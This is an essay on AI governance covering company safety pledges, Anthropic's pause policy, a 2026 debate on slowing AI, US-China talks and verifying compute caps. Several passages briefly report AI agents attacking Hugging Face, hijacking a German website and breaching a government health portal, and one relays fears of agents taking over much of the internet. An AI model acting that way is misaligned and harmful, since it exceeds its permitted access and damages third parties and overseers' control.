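The EU code is the only one of the five directly backed by a law. Companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and the Commission can fine a company that breaches those duties up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but objected to other parts, including the copyright rules. Both are still subject to the Act and have to show compliance in some other way.

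The White House Accord has four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. The accord does not create a common auditor or a standard test (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it imposes no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to remove the directors who would sit on the independent committee.

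### How well they kept earlier promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most detailed check so far. Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For example, a promise to protect model weights became three indicators, covering cybersecurity, insider threats and staff access. Each of the 16 companies scored a point for an indicator only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met that indicator.

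The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators) and Apple last with 13 percent (4 of 30). Apple had signed ten to twelve months after the others, so it had less time to act. The six highest scores, all at least 60 percent, belonged to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Those companies may take safety more seriously, but they are also large developers with more models to document and more staff to do it.

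Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This is worrying for any agreement to keep advanced models away from criminals or terrorists, but a low score does not prove poor security. A company may have good reasons not to publish how it guards its weights, and the pledge did not require it to. Some signatories also barely develop their own models. Wang and colleagues concluded that future commitments should specify in advance what evidence would count as compliance.

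The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did, because some would have tested their models without a pledge. To measure a pledge's effect, researchers would need to know what signatories did before signing and compare the signatories with similar companies that did not sign.

Companies also have a mixed record on government testing and the Seoul pledges. Four developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain to let governments test models before release. Six months later, three had still not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

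By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored those 12 frameworks between 8 and 35 percent on 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries. The scores measure the quality of the plans, not whether companies follow them. Zhipu was not among the 12. No well-known independent study has scored the Chinese commitments in the same way, so it is unclear whether Chinese companies keep their promises better or worse than American ones.

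### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. The promise was unusually demanding, and Anthropic did not ask competitors to do the same. A new version of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, removed the promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

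Anthropic argued that a careful company that stopped alone would let the least careful ones set the pace, and would lose the chance to study the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

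Critics objected that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are moving fast, which is when the new policy allows Anthropic to continue. Chris Painter of METR told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

In the model of two governments choosing between restraint and racing, restraint was worthwhile only because the other side might restrain itself in return. A company that pauses alone gets no such return, so it has some reason to make its promise conditional. But a promise to pause only when ahead may never take effect. Suppose company A is one month ahead of B and two months ahead of C, and each has promised to pause if it is at least three months ahead. None of them has to pause, even if all three would prefer a joint pause to a race.

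Each company could instead promise to pause if the other two did. That would solve the problem if the companies could check on one another, but it looks much more like an agreement between competitors, so competition law gives them a reason to prefer the weaker kind of promise.

### The 2026 debate on pacing

The argument about slowing AI development became public in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused one kind of training and slowed other development. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making models follow human intentions, publicly agreed, according to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*.

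A few days later, on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI progress. Amodei argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could make it improve faster than people could understand it. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's but were more capable could take over much of the internet. *Il Foglio* objected that he did not explain how he arrived at this forecast.

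Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He now thought that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law required it.
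- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support within hours, and Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". In China, the Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The proposal needed help from the US and Chinese governments, but it had more support from competing companies than from either government.

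The promise on evaluators soon led to a conflict between openness and trade secrets. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. By 15 October, six METR employees had equipment, office space and broad access at Anthropic, though not to customer data or the design of its models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Thezvi argues that this falls short of the access Amodei promised.

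Evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture for evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On the day they announced this, more than 100 researchers called for evaluators that have no other significant business with AI companies (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). The evaluator METR takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

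On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and would delay it further if its safeguards were not good enough by then. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help improve the next one, with an exception for safety research. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

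Amodei wants a law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself. He also wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of a model whose safeguards do not match its capabilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore end them without breaking a promise.

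The delay still reduces a company's lead over its competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, but the wait sets a company back by less than that because researchers can keep working with older models. Anthropic also continued to sell new products, and the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported that it had released two frontier models earlier in November.

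Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. This does not prove that investors welcome restraint. The same essay described how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had helped the company write software it used to buy, and Mynavi News linked that passage to a fall in the shares of several software companies.

### Company culture or market position?

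Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company recruits people who share their concerns. A cultural explanation would therefore predict that Anthropic would be the first to promise access for evaluators, as it was. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, offers a commercial explanation, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. A slowdown that keeps the companies in the same ranking benefits the leader more than its rivals.

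The timing of Anthropic's decisions fits the commercial explanation fairly well. In February it gave up a promise to pause, citing its competitors. In November, after commercial success, it chose to delay. If its culture stayed much the same over those nine months, culture alone cannot explain the change. But the Hugging Face attack and the warnings from staff came between the two decisions, and either could have led a sincere company to change course.

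The list of signatories is less informative. Nearly all large American developers signed the Seoul commitments and the Accord, whatever their culture or rank, because signing required little of them. The EU code separated companies more clearly because it was backed by law. Companies' position alone does not explain Meta's refusal or xAI's partial signature, since Mistral, a much smaller French developer, signed in full.

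Musk and Zuckerberg are a better comparison. Each controls his company, and Alberto considered both companies well behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet Musk backed Amodei's call and Zuckerberg did not. Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, so personal beliefs may explain the difference. His support was only a statement, though, and did not commit xAI to slowing down.

Anthropic's decision in January could reveal more about its motives. If a competitor has overtaken it by then and it still extends the delay because its safeguards are not ready, its market position will be a poor explanation for the delay. If it starts training on schedule, outsiders will need METR's findings to judge whether it did so because the safeguards were ready or because competitors were too close for it to wait longer.

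## Who takes part in the talks

A participant in AI talks can bring knowledge of the technology, the authority to make a commitment, or the power to obstruct an agreement reached without them. A company such as Anthropic can delay its own next model but cannot commit a state, and the officials who can commit a state usually know much less than the company does about how the models behave. Some earlier negotiations went wrong because no participant had the knowledge, others because none had the authority, and others because those with the power to obstruct were left out.

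In 1971 Henry Kissinger negotiated missile limits with the Soviet ambassador in secret, bypassing the official American delegation and its specialists. He gave the impression that Washington did not mind whether a freeze covered submarine-launched missiles, although this mattered a great deal to the American military. When the United States later asked to include them, the Soviet Union obtained a ceiling of 950 such missiles, against 710 for the United States. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, criticised this way of negotiating in *Doubletalk* (1980). AI negotiators without technical advice could make a similar mistake, such as limiting the computing power used to train a model without knowing that developers can also improve its results later by using more computing power for each answer.

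Negotiators need authority as well as knowledge. In July 1982 the American and Soviet negotiators on intermediate-range missiles, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the Swiss mountains. Both knew the weapons thoroughly, but neither had permission to make the deal, and both governments rejected it.

President Woodrow Wilson had the authority to sign the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but he had taken no senator with him to Paris, and the Senate rejected it. In 1945 the American delegation that helped write the United Nations Charter included the Senate's leading Democrat and leading Republican on foreign policy, and the Senate approved the charter by 89 votes to 2. The war had also changed many senators' minds, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of including senators in the delegation.

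### The expertise-authority gap

In its July 2026 analysis of the planned US-China dialogue, Asia Society argued that both governments have an expertise-authority gap, meaning that the people who understand AI models are not the ones with the power to decide. It listed five things that serious talks would need: the ability to test models, authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy, diplomatic coordination, and access to the top leaders. No agency in either country had all five. Presidents could therefore open a channel by endorsing talks, but would struggle to keep the talks producing results.

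The table gives the main bodies on each side, largely as Asia Society described them:

| Body | What it could bring | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| Treasury | Bessent's access to the president and his lead in the trade talks | Small staff, little experience with AI |
| CAISSI, formerly CAISI | Tests of advanced models, under agreements with five leading developers | No power over release |
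| National Security Agency | Cyber expertise and great weight in disputes between agencies | A spy agency is an awkward partner for first talks |
| State Department | Experience of arms control and escalation | Little knowledge of models |
| Energy Department | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024 | Narrow remit |
| **China** | | |
| Cyberspace Administration | Clears generative AI services before launch | Works mainly on content and data |
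| Planning commission (NDRC) | Influence over data centres, chips and investment | Not a technical agency |
| Foreign ministry | Represents China in AI talks | Cannot direct the other bodies |
| Police and state security ministries | Knowledge of cybercrime and intelligence threats | Mostly out of foreigners' sight |
| Military | Knowledge of military AI | Separate chain of command |
| CnAISDA | Access to China's leading safety researchers | No authority, and runs no tests itself |

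CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of research institutions that appeared in February 2025. Several of its members test AI models, so an American official looking for CAISI's counterpart would have to choose among them. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US export blacklist. Asia Society suggests watching whether China's team includes Zeng Yi, who heads a government-backed safety institute in Beijing and has advised the UN on AI.

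The American side has become more complicated since July because Bessent, who negotiates with China, is not a member of the new force that coordinates AI policy at home. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists the force's members, who come from intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The force will deal with AI companies, consumers and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), but its announced duties do not include talks with foreign governments.

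Even when the right people attend, secrecy rules can prevent them from sharing what they know. Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified benchmark to decide which models are dangerous enough for the government to examine before release. American officials who want to compare testing methods with their Chinese counterparts may therefore be unable to tell them what the US threshold is.

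The gap does not necessarily prevent agreement. Trade ministers rarely understand food chemistry, but they still sign food safety agreements because their specialists prepare the text. The September agreement on an incident channel shows that leaders can agree on AI before closing the gap. But the channel was still not working in mid-November, as Asia Society's argument would predict. Much of the public commentary on this problem comes from Paul Triolo, an honorary fellow of the Asia Society centre that published the analysis. Reuters, VOA and Brookings writers all cite him, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

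### Did staffing end the Geneva talks?

Asia Society's main example is the Geneva meeting of May 2024. It blames the lapse of those talks mainly on the use of generalists. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. The Chinese team came from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, although the ministry also has an arms control department.

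In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the same American team as technical experts. They say the discussion drifted into politics and trade because China sent political and foreign policy officials instead. Neither description is entirely accurate. Chhabra trained as a lawyer and Center as a historian, though both specialised in technology policy. According to China's announcement, officials from its science and industry ministries, planning commission and cyberspace regulator also took part.

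The two governments held no second session in the eight months between the Geneva meeting and the end of the Biden administration. The change of president cannot explain that, so the timing counts against the simplest version of the staffing argument. The reason may have been that nobody with technical staff had the job of preparing another meeting, but the dispute over chip controls and the approaching American election could also have been enough to prevent one.

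American and Chinese military officers, by comparison, meet under a 1998 agreement on safety at sea. They met in Shanghai in April 2025, less than three months after Trump returned to office and during a tariff fight. Career officers run these talks, so their survival fits Asia Society's theory. But they also rest on a written agreement, which the Geneva talks never produced. And China had cancelled the military talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Permanent staff may help talks survive a new president but not a political decision to stop them.

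### From diplomats to trade negotiators

The 2026 dialogue began at a much higher level. The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026), citing Reuters, reported plans for a separate meeting on AI in Beijing, although the US Treasury denied that any meeting was planned. China was considering Vice Premier He Lifeng or Ding Xuexiang to lead its side, and the US agenda included AI-directed cyberattacks and the alleged copying of American models. In the end, He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent and Trade Representative Greer during the trade talks in New York on 20 September. The state media account in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), devoted one sentence to AI.

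He Lifeng and Bessent can settle questions that the officials in Geneva would have had to refer to their governments. He Lifeng ran China's planning commission from 2017 to 2023, and Asia Society believes his associates there still give him influence. But neither man has a background in testing AI models, and neither government has published a list of the technical staff who attended. Holding the dialogue within trade talks also exposes it to trade disputes. If the trade truce lapses in January 2027, the AI talks could lose their main forum.

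The officials at the Shenzhen talks also had authority. According to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, the American side included Rubio, Bessent, Lutnick, Greer, the White House aide Stephen Miller and the ambassador to Beijing, and the Chinese side included Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Cai Qi. Cai's presence may have mattered most for AI because he has access to Xi. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, but the newspaper named nobody from the centre. The newspaper took its list from the television broadcast, so it may leave out advisers who were off camera.

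Trade talks have moved faster than AI talks since the summits. The US and China agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, which held its first meeting by video on 13 November, The Straits Times reported. Its farm working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Staffing explains part of the difference, because agriculture ministries already have staff who know the products and the rules, but farm trade is also an easier subject.

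No such group is known to exist for AI. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff in existing or new safety institutions. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that a warning about nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The channel would therefore need people who can judge a technical report within hours and are senior enough to contact a president's advisers at night.

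MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each delegation pair senior officials with experts. They want the talks to remain an exchange of methods, with neither side offering concessions. Delegates would then need less authority, but the talks could not produce the limits on AI that require negotiation.

### How scientists influenced nuclear talks

Experts can also influence governments from outside. The political scientist Peter Haas developed the idea of an epistemic community, a network of specialists, often from different countries, who advise governments on a problem. In his 1992 account, members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to promote. They have the most influence when leaders are unsure what their choices will lead to, and especially when members take jobs inside government.

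Haas had studied pollution in the Mediterranean, where Algeria at first saw pollution controls as a threat to its development. Its government became more cooperative as marine scientists gained a role in policy. In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler traced nuclear arms control to a similar group of American strategists and scientists. In the late 1950s they argued that rivals could make war less likely by limiting their weapons, even if they didn't give them up. Several joined President John F. Kennedy's administration, and their ideas then spread to the Soviet Union through official and unofficial contacts.

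AI researchers may not yet be an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because they disagree about the danger. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of respondents in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A leader who wanted to dismiss the risk could easily find an expert to support that view.

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is the most detailed history of scientists' influence on Soviet policy. Much of it concerns Pugwash, a series of conferences on nuclear weapons named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from ten countries first met in 1957. Soviet members needed official permission to attend and could rarely criticise their government in public, but they could bring arguments from the conferences back to the Soviet Union.

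At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed using sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear tests. Khrushchev mentioned the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December and offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. He believed American representatives had indicated that this would be enough. Kennedy replied that the official American figure was eight to ten. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the 1963 test-ban treaty did not cover underground tests. The scientists had supplied a useful method, but people without authority to settle the number of inspections had discussed it informally, which made the dispute worse.

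Evangelista gives the scientists more credit for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American scientists argued at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American group that such defences would encourage each side to build more missiles. Many Soviet participants rejected this argument at first, and in 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin told President Lyndon Johnson's team that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later the Soviet Union agreed to limit each country to two sites. The scientists' arguments probably helped, but Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that the United States would build a better system.

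Scientists had less success in Washington in the 1980s. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and allowed American seismologists to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. This showed that outsiders could monitor a ban from inside the country, but Ronald Reagan's administration continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. Evangelista argued that the structure of each state explains much of this pattern. Few people could reach a Soviet leader, but a leader they persuaded could impose the policy. In the United States, scientists and their opponents could both easily reach Congress and the press.

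If this applies to China, a handful of researchers with access to Xi could matter more than a large public campaign. The computer scientist Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, and in 2024 Xi published a friendly letter to Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist at Tsinghua. These contacts show that Xi respects certain scientists, but not whether he has changed a policy on their advice.

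### When a delegation keeps secrets from itself

In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, the Soviet side did not supply figures for its own weapons, so the Americans supplied them for both countries. Soviet diplomats were therefore learning about their own country's missiles from the Americans. According to John Newhouse's *Cold Dawn* (1973), General Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior member of the Soviet delegation, took an American delegate aside and told him that such details were strictly a military matter and there was no reason to disclose them in front of the civilians on the Soviet team.

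The story comes from an American account and may be exaggerated, but the problem was real. The American side had it too, since Kissinger was hiding his own back channel from the American delegation during the same negotiations. If AI talks cover military systems, Chinese diplomats may know little about what their armed forces have built, and US Treasury officials little about the Pentagon's programmes. A negotiator who describes the other side's capabilities too precisely could alarm its military and strengthen those who want to end the talks.

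### Unofficial talks on AI

Scientists and former officials have held their own talks on AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior researchers from China and the West since 2023. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio named five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving their makers. At the Venice meeting that September, participants asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

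Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, translates and reports on Chinese safety research and puts specialists from the two countries in touch. In July 2025 it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. The framework is more directly useful in practice than a joint statement because the laboratory develops and tests models itself.

Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and international security since 2019. Its participants have compiled a glossary of terms and worked through military scenarios. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, helped found it. She is honorary dean of a Tsinghua institute that the foreign ministry relies on for advice, so ideas from the dialogue could plausibly reach the government. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic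 and Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023.

Official US-China texts are hard to trace to these meetings. The best candidate is the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, a subject the Brookings-Tsinghua group had discussed. But the United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and Washington had urged China to do the same, so the wording has a clear official source. The unofficial talks may have helped Chinese officials accept it, but neither government has published records that would show this.

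The 2026 incident channel resembles the Venice proposal for emergency planning, but governments may not have taken the idea from it. They had been setting up crisis hotlines since 1963, and the attack on Hugging Face had just given them an obvious reason to want one for AI. Showing that researchers were responsible for the channel would require finding their proposal in an official memo written before the attack, or finding an official who remembers using it.

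Unofficial contacts may be more useful later than they appear now. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of electronic locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Earlier contact between experts made it easier for the United States to share this technology with the Soviet Union, while the lack of such contact impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. But knowledge that makes a system safer can also make it more useful. American officials worried that locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, and methods for controlling AI could likewise help China use AI for more military tasks. RAND therefore suggests starting with subjects such as risk management and incident reports.

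Chinese researchers argue that they cannot judge a model's safety without access to it, but many in Washington regard this argument as an attempt to obtain American technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Asia Society says American officials have not engaged seriously with China's safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended.

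### Executives who travel with leaders

Company executives have technical knowledge that few officials can match, but they usually also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended both the Beijing summit in May 2026 and the Washington summit in September. He knew what his chips could do and what Chinese customers wanted. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers based in China brought Nvidia $7.9 billion, about 8 percent of its revenue, in the three months to 26 July. It also reports that Huang's lobbying had helped reverse the ban on chip sales to China in 2025.

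An executive in the position of Nvidia's Jensen Huang gains if a deal on AI safety comes with looser chip controls. He could lose if the two governments limit the training of large models, because developers would need fewer chips. American AI developers, by contrast, benefit from tighter controls, which hold back their Chinese competitors. The US government also has a financial interest, because it takes 25 percent of the proceeds when Nvidia sells its H200 chips to China, as reported in VOA's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*.

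Huang was not on the original passenger list for the Beijing trip, but he joined the presidential plane in Alaska on 12 May after Trump called him. NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?*, drawing on American newspapers, says that Trump already knew of intelligence about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom some US officials suspected of working for Beijing. The two are not related. China denies that she worked for Beijing, the US attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion, and nobody has accused Huang or Nvidia of spying. Huang resigned in November after reports of this relationship and a second one.

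The case also shows how officials can try to remove an outsider from policy. In March, Rubio had overseen a classified memo on the matter that, according to a person familiar with it, stated the CIA's findings more strongly than the agency had. A former official told the Washington Post that some members of Trump's national security team wanted to destroy Huang's influence. They may have been sincerely concerned about security, but they also disagreed with Huang about chip sales.

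American law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, but an executive who travels as the president's guest is usually not an employee and so is not covered. Trade policy has a more orderly arrangement, in which industry advisers with security clearances have commented on American negotiating positions since the 1970s without joining the talks. AI negotiators could consult chip makers, developers and independent evaluators in the same way, which would let them hear from companies whose interests conflict.

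The US government has also considered giving companies a larger role. Before the September talks, it suggested that American and Chinese AI laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks, The Korea Times reported. Engineers could exchange technical details faster than diplomats, but each company would decide what to disclose about its own failures, and Chinese companies might need official permission to disclose anything.

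### States outside the room

Two governments can usually agree faster than forty. If each participant independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a text and all must agree, two will accept it 81 percent of the time, ten about 35 percent, and 38 (the number of founding members of WAICO) about 2 percent. In practice, large groups often avoid failure by weakening the text until nobody objects. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom therefore argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that states can cooperate more deeply if the most willing begin and admit others later.

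An agreement among only some countries works less well if an outsider can undo what the members achieve. Suppose three countries can train dangerous models. Each has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year without safeguards and a 2 percent chance with them, and the accidents are independent.

| Countries with safeguards | Chance of at least one serious accident |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
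| Two | 14% |
| All three | 6% |
| Two, while the third speeds up and its own risk rises to 25% | 28% |

A two-country agreement achieves almost two-thirds of the possible reduction if the third country carries on as before. If that country uses the chance to catch up and takes more risks, the whole benefit disappears.

Today the United States and China have most of the leading developers, so an agreement between them would cover much of the danger. Other states could still weaken it by hosting data centres for companies that want to avoid the limits or by supplying the equipment to make chips. When the United States restricted China's access to such equipment in October 2022, it also needed controls from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies made some of the most important machines. Those controls did not take effect until the following year. A developer outside the agreement could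 also publish a capable model for anyone to download, and governments could not recall the copies through a later treaty.

AI accidents also affect countries other than the United States and China. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in the spring of 2026, and Australia later said that one had breached a government health data portal. A warning channel between Washington and Beijing does not entitle Germany or Australia to a warning.

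The 1963 test ban is an encouraging precedent for limiting talks to a small group. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain completed it in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow. France and China refused to join. France tested weapons in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so until 1980. The three original parties kept the ban anyway, because they could continue testing underground and the outsiders' tests did not threaten their lead. An AI agreement would be harder to maintain if an outsider could overtake its members while they held back.

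Outsiders may also resist joining an arrangement they did not help write. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves, although other governments won changes before it opened for signature in 1968. China denounced the treaty as an attempt by the superpowers to keep a monopoly on nuclear weapons and did not join until 1992.

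## Carrying out and checking an agreement inside different systems

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power used to train any AI model. The agreement would bind the two governments, but companies own most of the data centres where training takes place. Each government would have to make the companies in its country comply, and then convince the other government that they had.

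*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. An operation is a single calculation with decimal numbers, and the total used in training is a rough guide to how capable a model could become. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cap on training is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

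An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the cap, but 10,000 would need 56 hours. An inspector who visited once a month could miss a forbidden run, and a regulator who read about it in a weekly report would be too late to stop it.

### From signature to data centre in China

| Step | Who must act | What they could gain by not acting | Who might notice |
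|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the cap into a domestic rule | Party leadership and State Council | An exemption for military projects | Foreign intelligence agencies |
| Count the chips | Ministries and cloud companies | Hiding smuggled chips, or how many China can make | Suppliers, foreign intelligence agencies |
| Approve training runs | A regulator | Avoiding a fight with a company that has powerful friends | Rival companies |
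| Inspect data centres | Local officials | Investment, tax revenue and prestige | Central inspectors, automatic meters |
| Report what the chips are doing | The company | A better model than its competitors have | Employees, party committee members |

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, would give this work to independent national regulators. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, includes a 20-year halt to the most powerful models and would let regulators license developers, stop training runs and dissolve companies.

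Chinese regulators don't have that kind of independence. When China set up an electricity regulator in 2003, the planning commission kept control of prices, and ten years later the government merged the regulator into another agency. In November 2020 the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised financial regulation in public. The Ant case is evidence of political control, but it also shows that a Chinese regulator with the leadership's backing can stop one of the country's most powerful companies within days. Such a regulator would probably enforce a cap well while Xi wanted it to, but could do little about a project he favoured.

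China already has part of the regulatory system it would need to carry out and check an agreement. Sheehan describes a flexible system of compulsory registration and testing, with technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government. But China's rules on generative AI apply to services for the public. A company that trains a model only for its own use can stay outside them, so regulators would need new powers over training.

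Counting the chips would also be awkward, because a company that had bought smuggled American chips would have to declare them. Washington would learn from the total how well its export controls were working. Beijing might therefore tolerate an incomplete count even if it intended to respect the cap.

### What false pollution readings show

Local officials could undermine the cap without the leadership's knowledge. This is a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone with other interests to do what you want on your behalf. China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s is unusually good evidence of this, because Beijing set targets for cleaner air while local officials handled the readings that showed whether they had met them.

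Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied what happened when Beijing automated air pollution monitors. Cities switched on different days, so a sudden jump at the switch was unlikely to come from the weather. Across 654 comparisons, reported levels of PM10 (small particles in the air) immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were correct, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution. In an earlier version of the study, Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air.

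Automation did not end the cheating. In 2016 officials in Xi'an blocked the air intakes of automatic monitors with cotton. Beijing also sent out inspection teams, which had visited every province by the end of 2017 and led to punishments for thousands of officials. But Valerie Karplus and Mengying Wu found in *Dynamic Responses of SO2 Pollution to China's Environmental Inspections* (2023) that pollution around coal power plants fell during inspections and then rebounded. Temporary visits would work even worse for a cap that a company can break in 56 hours. Meters on the chips would be more useful, provided local staff could not tamper with them.

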